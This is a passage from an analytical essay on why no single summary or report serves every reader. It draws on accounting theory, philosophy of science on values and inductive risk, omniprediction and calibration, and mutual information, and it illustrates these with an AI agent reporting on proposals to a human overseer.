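The accounting theorist R. J. Chambers replied that if Demski's proof stood, universities should stop teaching accounting and the learned professions should expel it. He did not expect this to happen, and compared accounting to chemistry about two centuries earlier, when chemists disagreed about what happens when something burns. But experiments could settle that disagreement because it was about a fact, while the bank and the buyer can agree on every fact about the firm and still want different accounts. Accountants can also accept the theorem and still study which report suits which decision.

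In an answer to Chambers, Demski attributes to him the more specific proposal that one form of accounting is preferable to all others, and that we should choose between two inferior forms by asking which comes closer to it. Under Demski's own assumptions, this ideal exists and is a report of the full facts. But the cost message and the harm message each leave out one of two facts, so calling one of them closer to the full report means deciding which omission matters more. Any measure of distance from the ideal would also be a score of the sort that the theorem excludes.

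B. E. Cushing responded in a 1977 article by narrowing the group whose agreement is necessary. In a comment on the article, Mary Bejan writes that Cushing calls an accounting principle optimal if all users can expect at least as high a payoff from it as from any alternative, "holding the principles used in all other areas of controversy constant". Cushing also argues that if people are rational and the information is public, it is enough to consider the people who use the financial statements.

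Leaving out people who ignore the statements does not make the remaining users agree, since both the cost reader and the harm reader may be among them. Who counts as a user also depends on what the agent publishes. The harm reader has no use for a report that gives only the price and ignores it, and the cost reader does the same with a report that gives only the danger. Each report then satisfies everyone who uses it, so both pass the test, and the test can't be used to choose between them.

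The clause about holding other principles constant applies only when the report has spare room. If everything else in the report stays fixed, a rule that discloses an extra fact refines the report and leaves no rational user worse off. But when the report is full, the agent can add the price only by removing something else, so it cannot hold the rest constant.

One can also restrict the decisions. Fellingham and Lin (2018), in *Is Accounting an Information Science?*, obtain a complete ranking this way. Their readers are investors who want the highest long-run growth rate of their wealth. The investor can bet on each state separately, and a bet on state *i* pays *y*ᵢ for every unit staked if that state occurs. If the investor stakes a fraction *b*ᵢ of their wealth on each state, the expected growth rate is

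$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_i p_i\ln(b_i y_i).$$

The best policy is to set *b*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ, whatever the payouts are. After receiving a message, the investor does the same with the updated probabilities. The payouts contribute Σ *p*ᵢ ln *y*ᵢ to the growth rate with or without the message, so they cancel when we calculate what the message is worth. The gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[r]=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=I(X;Y),$$

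where *Y* is the state, *X* is the message, and *H* is Shannon's entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, which measures uncertainty. The difference *I*(*X*;*Y*) is called mutual information. It depends only on probabilities, so all such investors with the same beliefs rank all reports in the same way, even if they face different payouts.

The four equally likely states have entropy ln 4. "Cheap?" leaves two equally likely states, so it is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69. "Safe?" is worth the same, and so is "are price and danger both low or both high?" "Both cheap and safe?" is worth only about 0.56, because it usually leaves three states open. The investors agree about everything, but three different messages tie for best, so even this class has no canonical one-bit summary unless the probabilities happen to break the tie.

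The agreement also depends on every investor being able to bet on every state. Fellingham and Lin express this by requiring the payoff table to have full rank. They also require that prices leave no opportunity for riskless profit, which keeps the payouts positive. An investor who can bet on the price of the proposal but not on its danger gains 0.69 from "cheap?" and nothing from "safe?". Most overseers resemble this investor more than the ones in the theorem, because someone who can only approve or decline cannot spread a stake over four states.

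A weaker restriction on readers' values rules out some summaries but doesn't identify a single best one. In the example of the three coin tosses, an agent limited to two messages can divide the four possible counts of heads between them in seven ways. If readers care only whether the coin is biased, some of these divisions are never the only best one for any reader. No such reader needs a message that means "either no heads or three heads". More heads always make bias more probable, so if one action is better than another after both no heads and three heads, it is also better after one or two.

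This leaves three divisions, each separating low counts from high ones at a different point. For a reader who can buy the ticket that pays 1 if the coin is biased, the best division depends on the ticket's price.

| Price of the ticket | Buy after | Best one-bit message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 2 or 3 heads | Any heads? |
| 0.4 | 2 or 3 heads | At least two heads? |
| 0.65 | 3 heads | All heads? |

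So these readers agree on what they want to learn about and on which direction each piece of evidence points, but no single summary is best for all of them.

Some classes of readers do have a best short summary. Suppose each reader of the original proposal makes two decisions: which budget to charge, which depends on whether the proposal is cheap, and whether to release the work to all customers at once, which depends on whether it is safe. A correct choice of budget is worth *c* and a correct release decision is worth *h*. With no information, a reader gets each decision right half the time. The gains from the possible one-bit messages are as follows.

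- "Cheap?" makes the budget decision always right and leaves the other a guess, for a gain of *c*/2.
- "Safe?" gives a gain of *h*/2 in the same way.
- A message that singles out one of the four states, such as "both cheap and safe?", makes each decision right three times out of four, for a gain of (*c* + *h*)/4.
- "Do price and danger point the same way?" gives no gain.

For every reader whose *c* is larger than *h*, "cheap?" is the only best message, because (*c* + *h*)/4 is halfway between *c*/2 and *h*/2. It is lossy, because these readers would all also have used the answer about safety, but it is canonical for an infinite class of utility functions. The agent can choose it without knowing *c* or *h*, as long as it knows which of the two decisions matters more to its readers.

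### A limit that allows a best report

The negative result depends on what limits the report. In some cases, the reader has plenty of time, but the agent must keep a secret. *Inferentially-Private Private Information* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that publishes its quarterly earnings and wants to hide its business strategy. The two are correlated, so an honest earnings report leaks something about the strategy.

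Suppose the company follows strategy A or strategy B with equal probability. Earnings are good with probability 3/4 under A and 1/4 under B. If the company announced good earnings, readers could conclude that it was following A with probability 3/4. To reveal nothing about its strategy, the company must make each message equally likely under A and B. The following rule achieves this.

| Strategy and earnings | "Good" | "No comment" | "Bad" |
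|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A, bad | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, good | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, bad | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Under both A and B, "good" and "bad" each have probability 1/4, and "no comment" has probability 1/2. For "good" under A, the calculation is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. "Good" and "bad" are always true, and "no comment" leaves the reader at even odds.

Among reports that keep the strategy completely secret, this one is best for every reader who cares about the earnings, whatever their utility function. It is also unique, apart from trivial changes such as using two words for the same message. Wang and colleagues credit this case to earlier work by He and colleagues, and extend it to a company that is willing to reveal a little, as long as no message multiplies the odds of one strategy against the other by more than a fixed factor. With two strategies, a unique report is still best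 for every such reader, and it needs at most four messages.

The reason is that secrecy limits how often the company can give definite news. Earnings are good only a quarter of the time under B, so a message that guarantees good earnings can be sent with probability at most 1/4 under B. Complete secrecy requires the message to be equally likely under A, so the same limit applies there. Similar reasoning limits guaranteed bad news to 1/4. The company can reach both limits at once, so a reader who wants reliable good news and a reader who wants reliable bad news do not have to compete. They would have to if the number of messages were limited, as the sales manager and the engineer did.

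If the company accepts that a message may double the odds, it can give definite good news half the time under A and a quarter of the time under B, and definite bad news a quarter of the time under A and half the time under B. The remaining messages are "probably good", which means a 2/3 chance that earnings are good, and "probably bad", which means a 1/3 chance. For an investor who gains 1 by investing when earnings are good and loses 1 by investing when they are bad, the completely secret report is worth 0.25, the looser one about 0.42, and the full facts 0.5. Every other reader also does at least as well with the looser report as with the secret one.

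The example depends on earnings and the secret each having only two possible values. With three or more possible strategies, Wang and colleagues do not offer one report for everyone, but give a method of computing the best report that takes the reader's utility function as an input. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) considers more general limits on what a report may reveal, and describes the best reports as built from a frontier, a set of alternatives none of which is better than another for all readers. The paper does not give a general method for finding that frontier.

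Competition also returns when a report has several recipients and no recipient's message may reveal anything about another's. *Private Private Information* (2021) describes the conflict for two people. Each would like to learn the state exactly, but if both did, they would have the same information, and each could infer the other's message from their own. So one can have a perfect report only if the other doesn't.

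### Why the choice still matters

Although no summary is best for all readers, some summaries are better than others for nearly every individual reader, so an agent's choice of what to write still matters. An agent that sends the cost reader the harm message has made a mistake, even if someone else would have found the message useful.

An agent that knows nothing about its overseer can also discard some summaries, such as a noisy version of a message it could send accurately, or a report that leaves part of the capacity unused. The remaining summaries include every partition that uses the whole capacity. Each of these partitions is some reader's unique favourite, so each is maximal in Whitmeyer's sense.

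Many of those readers are strange, however. The agent in the migration example has 2^2000 states to summarize. If it has room for one bit, almost all the ways of dividing the states into two groups are arbitrary lists that nobody could describe without reading them out. The proof includes a reader who gains utility from knowing which list the state is on, and this reader counts as much as someone who wants to know whether customers will lose their data. Any sensible agent would ignore the first reader, but doing so relies on an assumption about what people value.

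## Reporting probabilities and leaving the valuation to the reader

An agent might avoid assuming its readers' values by reporting only how likely each outcome is. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain doesn't need to know whether a listener is planning a wedding or hoping to save a crop. Each listener combines the same number with their own view of how good or bad rain would be for them.

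The proposal applies when the agent is uncertain. An agent that has studied a migration plan may know every relevant fact about the code and still not know whether the deployment will fail, just as someone who has seen every toss of a coin may not know whether it is biased. If readers care only about the outcome, an exact report of its probabilities contains everything the agent knows that they could use, for the same reason that the number of heads was a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias. Such a report may still be too long to read, and the agent may not be able to write one without making value judgements of its own.

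### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Philosophers of science argued about this in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from three premises:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

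Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of their job. We would want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin, but would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. As Winsberg (2024) explains in *Managing Values in Science*, someone who allows three times as much doubt about the buckles as about the drug must think that being poisoned is three times as bad as having a buckle fail.

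In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey accepted that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejected the first premise. He pointed out that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions. The hypothesis "This vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and someone might be confident enough in it to inoculate a monkey but not a child.

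Suppose there is a 2% chance that the vaccine is contaminated. A physician gains 1 by using a clean vaccine and loses 999 by using a contaminated one, so using this one is worth 0.98 − 19.98 = −19. A vet gains 1 or loses 9, so using it is worth 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8. If a scientist accepts the hypothesis and both readers act on that, the physician loses 19 on average. If the scientist rejects it, the vet misses out on 0.8. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve this, as Jeffrey notes, because it is wrong for every reader with less at stake. But if the scientist reports "2%", both readers choose correctly. (The scientist could also make a separate decision for each reader, but would then need to know what each of them has at stake.)

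Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that determining that a hypothesis has probability *p* means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, including hypotheses about probabilities. This is plausible for beliefs, since a person can be 70% sure of rain without first accepting the claim "I am 70% sure". It is less convincing for reports, because writing down "70%" is an action with consequences. Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, which needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. He also conceded that his view doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

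The dispute continues. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's later supporters have not refuted Jeffrey's objection. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, considers what a perfect scientist who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility would do. Dressel concludes that nothing forces this scientist to make ethical judgements in a way that undermines value-free science, but that in some cases they should do so anyway.

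Rudner's first premise seems too strong as a claim about all of science, but the rest of the argument holds for anyone who has to answer yes or no. An overseer who asks "is it safe?" and has room for only a one-bit answer puts the agent in that position. Jeffrey's alternative needs more capacity, because a percentage rounded to a whole number has 101 possible values, which takes almost seven bits.

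### Fitting a belief into a reporting scale

The philosopher Katie Steele revived Rudner's conclusion by weakening his first premise. Even if advisers don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, they have to report their beliefs in a prescribed form. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Steele argues that this requires value judgments, because the reporting scale is coarser than the beliefs advisers must fit into it. She also repairs Rudner's argument about accepting probabilities by distinguishing private decisions from public ones, since advisers choose what to publish even if they don't choose what to believe.

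Suppose a laboratory tests vaccine lots with a 0.01%, 2% or 50% chance of contamination, all equally common, and can report the risk only as "low" or "high". A physician should use a lot only if the risk is below 0.1%, and a vet only if it is below 10%. The laboratory has to decide which word covers 2%.

- If 2% is "low", a lot with that label has an average risk of about 1%. The physician refuses every lot, including the cleanest.
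- If 2% is "high", a lot with that label has an average risk of 26%. The vet refuses the 2% lots, which they should have used.

Steele's objection is therefore an example of the general problem with short summaries. The ticket buyers in the coin example also disagreed, for the same reason, about where to divide a scale.

A finer scale makes the problem smaller, and we can calculate by how much. Let a reader gain *g* by approving something that succeeds and lose *l* by approving something that fails. If the probability of failure is *p*, approving is worth

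$$g(1-p)-lp=g-(g+l)\,p.$$

A reported probability that is off by δ can change the reader's decision only if the true value of approving is within (*g* + *l*)δ of zero, so the reader loses at most that much. Rounding to the nearest whole percent gives an error of at most 0.005. Since *g* + *l* is 10 for the vet and 1,000 for the physician, the vet can lose at most 0.05 from rounding, but the physician can lose up to 5. Reducing the physician's maximum loss to 0.05 would require steps of 0.01%, and therefore fourteen bits to report the probability.

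Steele's objection is serious for verbal scales and one-word verdicts, but for a single yes-or-no outcome an agent can nearly eliminate the problem by reporting the probability to a few more digits. The agent needs to know roughly how much its readers have at stake, which is much less than knowing their utility functions.

Reporting a probability more precisely doesn't help if values have already influenced it. Winsberg gives the example of a pedestrian who asks an expert on trucks whether there is time to cross the road. A yes-or-no answer combines an estimate of when the truck will arrive with a view of how bad it would be to be hit, and even the expert may find it hard to tell how much each contributed. An adviser worried about children might report a 2% risk of contamination as 12%. The vet, whose limit is 10%, would then refuse a vaccine that was worth using. Winsberg argues that beliefs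 and values are distinct in principle but nearly impossible to separate in practice. If this is also true of AI agents, the probability an agent gives its overseer may already reflect some of the agent's values.

### Hedging until nothing is doubtful

Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any precise probability. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can remain neutral even then. Betz reconstructs the critics' case as follows:

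1. To arrive at results that matter for policy, scientists must accept or reject plain hypotheses, such as "dioxins cause cancer", under uncertainty.
2. To do so, they must choose how large a chance of error to tolerate, and this choice affects the results.
3. Neither logic nor evidence determines how large it should be.

The results would then depend on arbitrary choices, which the critics say scientists must, or ought to, make on the basis of values. Betz finds the argument convincing if its first premise is true, but denies that premise. Scientists can instead report hedged hypotheses by giving a range, describing an outcome as possible, or making a result conditional on an assumption. For example, *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* counts the confidence intervals that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports for vaccine effectiveness as quantitative hedging.

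Betz's main example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest, scientists barely understand the process that determines a quantity, and at the highest they can give its full probability distribution. In between, they may know only whether the quantity will rise or fall, its order of magnitude, a range, or the probability of some event. Authors should make only the kind of statement that their level of understanding supports, and at the lowest level they may report that they don't know.

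A critic can widen the first premise to include hedged hypotheses, which makes it almost trivially true, but then the second premise has to cover them too. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that it does. Deciding that an estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough means judging that any remaining error won't matter much, which Douglas regards as a moral judgement. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as "coal burns" or "plutonium is toxic". These statements might also be wrong in principle, but nobody weighs the consequences of error before relying on them. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a position between the two, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the report.

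I find Betz persuasive on whether a writer can avoid asserting anything doubtful.

But a summary also has to be informative, and every hedge makes it longer or weaker. "Data loss is possible" is true of almost any migration, so an overseer learns very little from it. Betz also recommends repeating an analysis under different assumptions and reporting all the results. With six doubtful assumptions and three plausible values for each, there are 3^6 = 729 results. An agent that can show only one has to choose between, say, the worst case and a typical case, and cautious and bold overseers would want different ones.

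Betz mentions a similar worry, that policymakers may ignore overly nuanced advice, and notes that the philosophers who raise it give no detailed evidence. He also concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, but he treats this as a practical obstacle to an ideal still worth pursuing. An agent whose overseer has a few minutes to read has to solve that practical problem.

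### One predictor for many losses

Machine-learning researchers have turned Jeffrey's proposal into a mathematical definition. Suppose a predictor takes the features *x* of a case, such as the size of a code change, and estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome *y*, such as failure. A loss function ℓ(*y*,*a*) measures how bad action *a* is when the outcome is *y*, so it is a utility function with the sign reversed. Researchers usually train a separate model for each loss function. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proposes training a single predictor that can later be used with many loss functions without returning to the data.

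The true probabilities would do this perfectly. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains why. If the probability of *y* = 1 is *p*, the best action for a reader with loss ℓ is

$$k_\ell(p)=\arg\min_a\,\big[p\,\ell(1,a)+(1-p)\,\ell(0,a)\big].$$

The features don't appear in this formula, so a reader who knows *p* and their own losses needs nothing else. The function *k*ℓ is the post-processing step and corresponds to Jeffrey's physician seeing "2%" and deciding not to inoculate.

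Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, so the definition asks for less. Take a class of loss functions *L* and a class *C* of rules that choose an action directly from the features. A predictor *f* is an omnipredictor for *L* and *C*, with error ε, if every loss ℓ in *L* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,k_\ell(f(x)))\big]\le\min_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,c(x))\big]+\varepsilon.$$

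Every reader who acts on *f* does almost as well as they would with the rule in *C* that is best for their own losses.

Such predictors exist under quite general conditions. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) states that efficient omnipredictors for convex losses exist for any data distribution and any comparison class. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) recounts that the original work also showed how to learn them efficiently if the comparison class meets a basic learnability condition and small changes in the action never change the loss abruptly. Choosing whether to approve a proposal fits these conditions if the action is the probability of approving.

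The guarantee is only as strong as the comparison class *C*. Suppose *C* contains only rules that ignore the features and take the same action every time. If 20% of all proposals fail, a predictor that assigns every proposal a 20% chance of failure is a perfect omnipredictor, because it leads each reader to their best constant action, but it can't help them tell one proposal from another. If *C* contains every possible rule, the predictor must let readers decide as well as they would with the true probabilities.

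*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies a comparison class between these extremes.

The paper studies how to adjust an existing predictor's output so that every reader does at least as well as with any other adjustment in a given class. One such class is the monotone adjustments, which never give a higher score a lower probability than a lower score. For this class, a 1955 method called Pool Adjacent Violators produces a predictor that meets this standard, known as an omnipredictor. The method starts with the observed frequency of the outcome at each score and merges neighbouring scores whenever the higher score has the lower frequency.

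Suppose an agent gives proposals a risk score from 1 to 4, and equally many proposals receive each score.

| Risk score | Share that fail | Probability after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% |

A cautious reader gains 1 from approving a success and loses 3 from approving a failure, so they approve when the risk is below 25%. With the merged probabilities, they approve only proposals with score 1. On four proposals, one with each score, they earn an average total of 0.6, and no other cutoff score would earn them more. A bolder reader, who gains 7 from a success and loses 13 from a failure, approves when the risk is below 35%. They approve scores 1 to 3 and earn an average total of 7, which is also the most they could earn with any cutoff.

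The merged report has three possible messages instead of four, but it serves both readers as well as any cutoff on the score could. With the original frequencies, both readers would do better by approving scores 1 and 3 and rejecting score 2, earning 0.8 and 8. The merged report is best for everyone only compared with rules that preserve the order of the scores.

### Forecasts for an unknown decision-maker

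An agent that makes a series of forecasts without knowing who will use them can instead aim to limit how much any reader regrets relying on them. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) measures this regret as the reader's total loss minus the loss they would have had from always taking the single action that was best in hindsight.

Forecasters often judge themselves by one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Kleinberg and colleagues show that optimizing one such rule cannot guarantee low regret for all readers. For example, suppose an agent forecasts a 10% risk of failure for half of its proposals and 80% for the other half, but 20% of the first half and 80% of the second actually fail. The agent's Brier score is 0.165, much better than the 0.25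 it would get by always forecasting the overall rate of 50%.

A reader who gains 3 from approving a success and loses 17 from approving a failure should approve a proposal when its risk of failure is below 15%. They therefore approve every proposal with a forecast risk of 10%, expecting to gain 1 on average from each. But the true risk is 20%, so they lose 1 on average from each approval. After a hundred proposals they have lost about 50, and would have done better to decline everything.

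U-calibration error is the largest regret under any bounded scoring rule:

$$\mathrm{UCal}=\max_{S}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(p_t,y_t)-\min_q\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(q,y_t)\Big].$$

Here *p*ₜ is the forecast, *y*ₜ is the outcome, *q* is a constant forecast, and *S* is a scoring rule that assigns penalties and rewards honest forecasts. The maximum covers every reader because each utility function defines a scoring rule whose penalty is the loss a reader suffers by acting on the forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every reader's average regret tends to zero exactly when the average U-calibration error does. They also give a forecasting algorithm whose total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, so a hundred times as many forecasts bring at most about ten times as much regret. This growth rate matches the best rate for a single scoring rule.

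Forecasts are calibrated if events with a 10% forecast happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibrated forecasts give every reader low regret, but calibration is harder to guarantee than low regret, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that low regret doesn't require it. Suppose half of the proposals are given a 15% chance of failure and none of them fail, while the other half are given a 40% chance and 40% of them fail. The 15% forecasts are miscalibrated, but no reader would have done better by taking the same action on every proposal.

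Some readers would still have preferred accurate forecasts. Someone who gains 1 from a good proposal and loses 9 from a bad one approves only when the probability of a loss is below 10%, so they decline every proposal and earn nothing. Accurate forecasts would have let them approve half of the proposals and gain 1 from each. They have no regret only because always approving would have been worse than always declining. Low regret for everyone therefore protects readers against misleading forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the most useful report.

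### Which outcomes get a probability

All these guarantees assume that somebody has already decided what to forecast. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* notes that one number describes the whole distribution of a single yes-or-no outcome. More complicated outcomes need more numbers, and how many depends on what readers might value.

Suppose that every utility function in a class is a weighted sum of the same *d* functions of the outcome, with weights that depend on the action:

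$$u(y,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j(a)\,h_j(y).$$

The expected utility of an action is then the same weighted sum of the averages of *h*₁ to *h*_d, so any reader in the class needs only those *d* averages. The smallest possible *d* is the rank of the class. The approximate rank is the smallest possible *d* when the sums only have to be close to the true utilities.

If a migration may cause a delay, and for every reader each extra day is as bad as the last, reporting the average delay is enough. It isn't enough for a reader whose client will cancel after seven days. A guaranteed five-day delay and an even chance of no delay or a ten-day delay both average five days, but only the second puts this reader's contract at risk.

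Combinations of attributes make the list grow much faster. Suppose a proposal has a 60% chance of being cheap and a 60% chance of being safe. The cost reader and the harm reader can each decide from one of these numbers, but the strict reader needs the probability that the proposal is both cheap and safe, which could be anything from 20% to 60%. Approving is therefore worth between −0.6 and +0.2 to the strict reader, so they can't decide from the two percentages alone.

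With *n* yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^*n* combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so an agent has to report only 2^*n* − 1 of them. It can report fewer if it can assume something about its readers' utility functions.

| What readers may care about | Numbers needed | 2 attributes | 10 attributes | 20 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attribute separately | *n* | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Attributes and pairs of attributes | *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 3 | 55 | 210 |
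| Any combination | 2^*n* − 1 | 3 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

Reports higher in the table are shorter because they leave out information that some readers need. An agent that reports only the separate probabilities assumes that no reader's utility depends on a combination of attributes, but the strict reader's does. It could instead assume that the attributes are independent, so that readers can multiply the probabilities themselves. This assumption is about the world, so the agent can check it against its evidence, but it will often be false because the same fault can make a proposal both expensive and harmful.

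The agent must also decide what each attribute means. Winsberg, following Jeffrey, points out that a defective belt buckle can embarrass someone in a classroom or kill someone on a mountain. A buckle might reliably hold up trousers but break under a climber's weight, so a reported probability that "the buckle is sound" could be accurate for a teacher and dangerously misleading for a climber.

Defenders of value-free science answer this in their own field by placing the choice of questions outside the scientific method. They accept that values influence which questions scientists study, but say the method begins once there is a hypothesis to test. Rudner accepted this division and based his argument on what happens afterwards. An agent that writes a summary can't set the choice of questions aside so easily, because choosing what to include is a large part of its task. If its overseer has named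 the outcomes that matter, the agent can report their probabilities and leave the valuation to the overseer. Otherwise, the agent has to choose the outcomes itself. In the migration example, an overseer who reads one page can apply their own utilities to the fifty probabilities it contains, but not to the 1,950 that the agent left out.

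## Criteria that rank summaries without naming a reader

An agent that has to choose fifty facts out of 2,000 could use a formula to score every possible summary. At least one summary will always have the top score, even when readers disagree about which is best. By Demski's theorem, no score can match every reader's ranking, but one might still be a fair compromise. The agent could score a summary by the information it carries, by its value to the reader it serves worst, or by its average value to all readers. None of these scores requires naming a reader, but each depends on a judgement about what matters, and they can select different summaries.

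### Mutual information and log loss

Mutual information, *I*(*S*;*M*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*M*), is the average amount by which a message *M* reduces the entropy of the state *S*. Fellingham and Lin's investors, who could bet on every state, ranked reports by it, and "cheap?", "safe?" and "do price and danger point the same way?" tied for first. Each of these three splits the states evenly and carries 1 bit, while "both cheap and safe?" carries about 0.811 bits. But "both cheap and safe?" is worth 0.25 to the strict reader and the other three are worth 0, so an agent that maximized mutual information would never send the only message this reader can use.

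Mutual information also equals the value of a summary to a forecaster who announces a probability *q*(*s*) for every state and loses −log₂ *q*(*s*), where *s* is the true state. This penalty, known as log loss, is 1 bit if they gave the true state a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if they gave it 1/4, and infinite if they ruled it out. They minimize their expected loss by announcing their posterior. That loss is *H*(*S*) without the message and averages *H*(*S*|*M*) with it, so the message reduces it by *I*(*S*;*M*) on average. The forecaster wants to predict the whole state, so an uncertain detail of a log file matters to them as much as an equally uncertain loss of data.

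There is a serious case for using log loss when nobody knows what readers want. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, consider a weather forecaster whose users may judge the forecasts by different measures. If the true probability of rain is *p* and the forecaster announces *q*, the extra expected log loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

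$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Painsky and Wornell prove that for any loss function that is smooth, convex and rewards honest forecasts, the extra loss from a wrong forecast is at most a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast. For squared error the constant is 1. Announcing 10% when the truth is 20% adds 0.01 to the expected squared error, and the divergence is 0.044. A forecaster who keeps the divergence small therefore keeps the extra loss small under each of these loss functions. They also extend the result to outcomes with more than two possible values.

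The constant depends on the loss function, so a user with a hundred times as much at stake gets a guarantee a hundred times weaker. The theorem also leaves out overseers who can only approve or decline, because their loss jumps when the forecast crosses their threshold. For an overseer who gains *g* from a success and loses *l* from a failure, the divergence guarantees only that a wrong forecast lowers the overseer's expected payoff by at most (*g* + *l*)√(*D*_KL/2). To halve that maximum, the forecaster has to cut the divergence to a quarter.

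A bolder argument is that log loss is the only reasonable choice. *Vector Gaussian CEO Problem Under Logarithmic Loss and Applications* (2018) reports a theorem by Jiao and colleagues to this effect. If there are more than two states and the loss function satisfies a data-processing condition, mutual information alone determines how much a message reduces the lowest achievable loss. The paper describes these conditions as mild, but they exclude everyone who cares more about one of two equally uncertain facts. For example, the answers to "cheap?" and "safe?" each carry one bit, so anyone whose loss function meets the conditions must find them equally useful, which neither the cost reader nor the harm reader does.

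*Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) proves that any compression problem with messages of fixed length has an equivalent problem with log loss, in which the same schemes are best. As Painsky and Wornell point out, this requires a suitable choice of the answers a reader may give, and that choice can contain the reader's values. Suppose a reader may announce only "75% likely to be cheap" or "75% likely to be expensive", and must give even odds of harm either way. They lose about 1.4 bits if they are right about the price and 3 bits if they are wrong, whatever the danger. The best one-bit message for them therefore tells them whether the option is cheap, and learning whether it is safe doesn't help them.

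### Mutual information as a score for written summaries

Researchers already use mutual information to evaluate automatic summaries. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, propose it for cases in which the summarizer doesn't know what its readers will do with the text. They give the example of an adviser who briefs a politician, and count the briefing as a success if it leads to the same decisions as the full source. If the reader's task is to classify the source, they prove that the probability of error is at most

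$$1-\kappa\,e^{I},$$

where *I* is the mutual information in natural logarithms and κ doesn't depend on the summary. More information gives a better guarantee for every such task. In their experiments, mutual information also predicted how well summaries preserved the results of later tasks, and it correlated with scores from models trained to imitate human judgements.

However, a summary with a better guarantee can lead to more errors. In the four-state example κ is 1/4, so the error is at most 50% with "cheap?" and at most 56% with "both cheap and safe?". But if the strict reader has to classify proposals by whether they are both cheap and safe, they are wrong 25% of the time with "cheap?" and never with the other message. The bound also counts every mistake equally, whether it is using a contaminated vaccine or discarding a clean one.

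He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, studied systems in which a small language model condenses documents for a larger one that answers questions. A compressor with 7 billion parameters was 1.6 times as accurate as one with 1.5 billion from the same family, and it conveyed 5.5 times as much mutual information per token. Across their experiments, information per token was closely related to the whole system's performance. They call the measure task-independent, but each compressor saw the question before writing, and the score measures information given that question. This is good evidence that better summarizers retain more of a document when they know what the reader wants to find out, but it doesn't show what an agent should retain without that knowledge.

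*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) treats mutual information, like compression rate and reconstruction error, as a useful diagnostic. None of these equals the loss from the resulting decisions, so the paper measures that loss directly.

### A less informative alarm that is worth more

Discarding information before sending a message can even help when messages are noisy. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order*, by Rauh and colleagues, gives an example with three states, which we can describe as the possible conditions of a server.

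| Condition | Probability | Chance that the detailed alarm sounds | Chance that the coarse alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3/8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Memory leak | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Corrupt disk | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The coarse alarm works like the detailed alarm but has a less informative input, which shows only whether the disk is corrupt or sound. If the disk is sound, the coarse alarm picks "healthy" or "memory leak" at random and then does what the detailed alarm would do in that state.

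An engineer has time for one repair and gains 1 by fixing a leak or replacing a corrupt disk. With the coarse alarm, the engineer replaces the disk if the alarm sounds and looks for a leak otherwise. This policy succeeds whenever the disk is corrupt and in two thirds of the leaks, so it is worth 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. With the detailed alarm, the same policy fixes only a third of the leaks and is worth 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and no other policy is worth more. But the detailed alarm carries more information about the server, about 0.66 bits compared with 0.31 for the coarse one.

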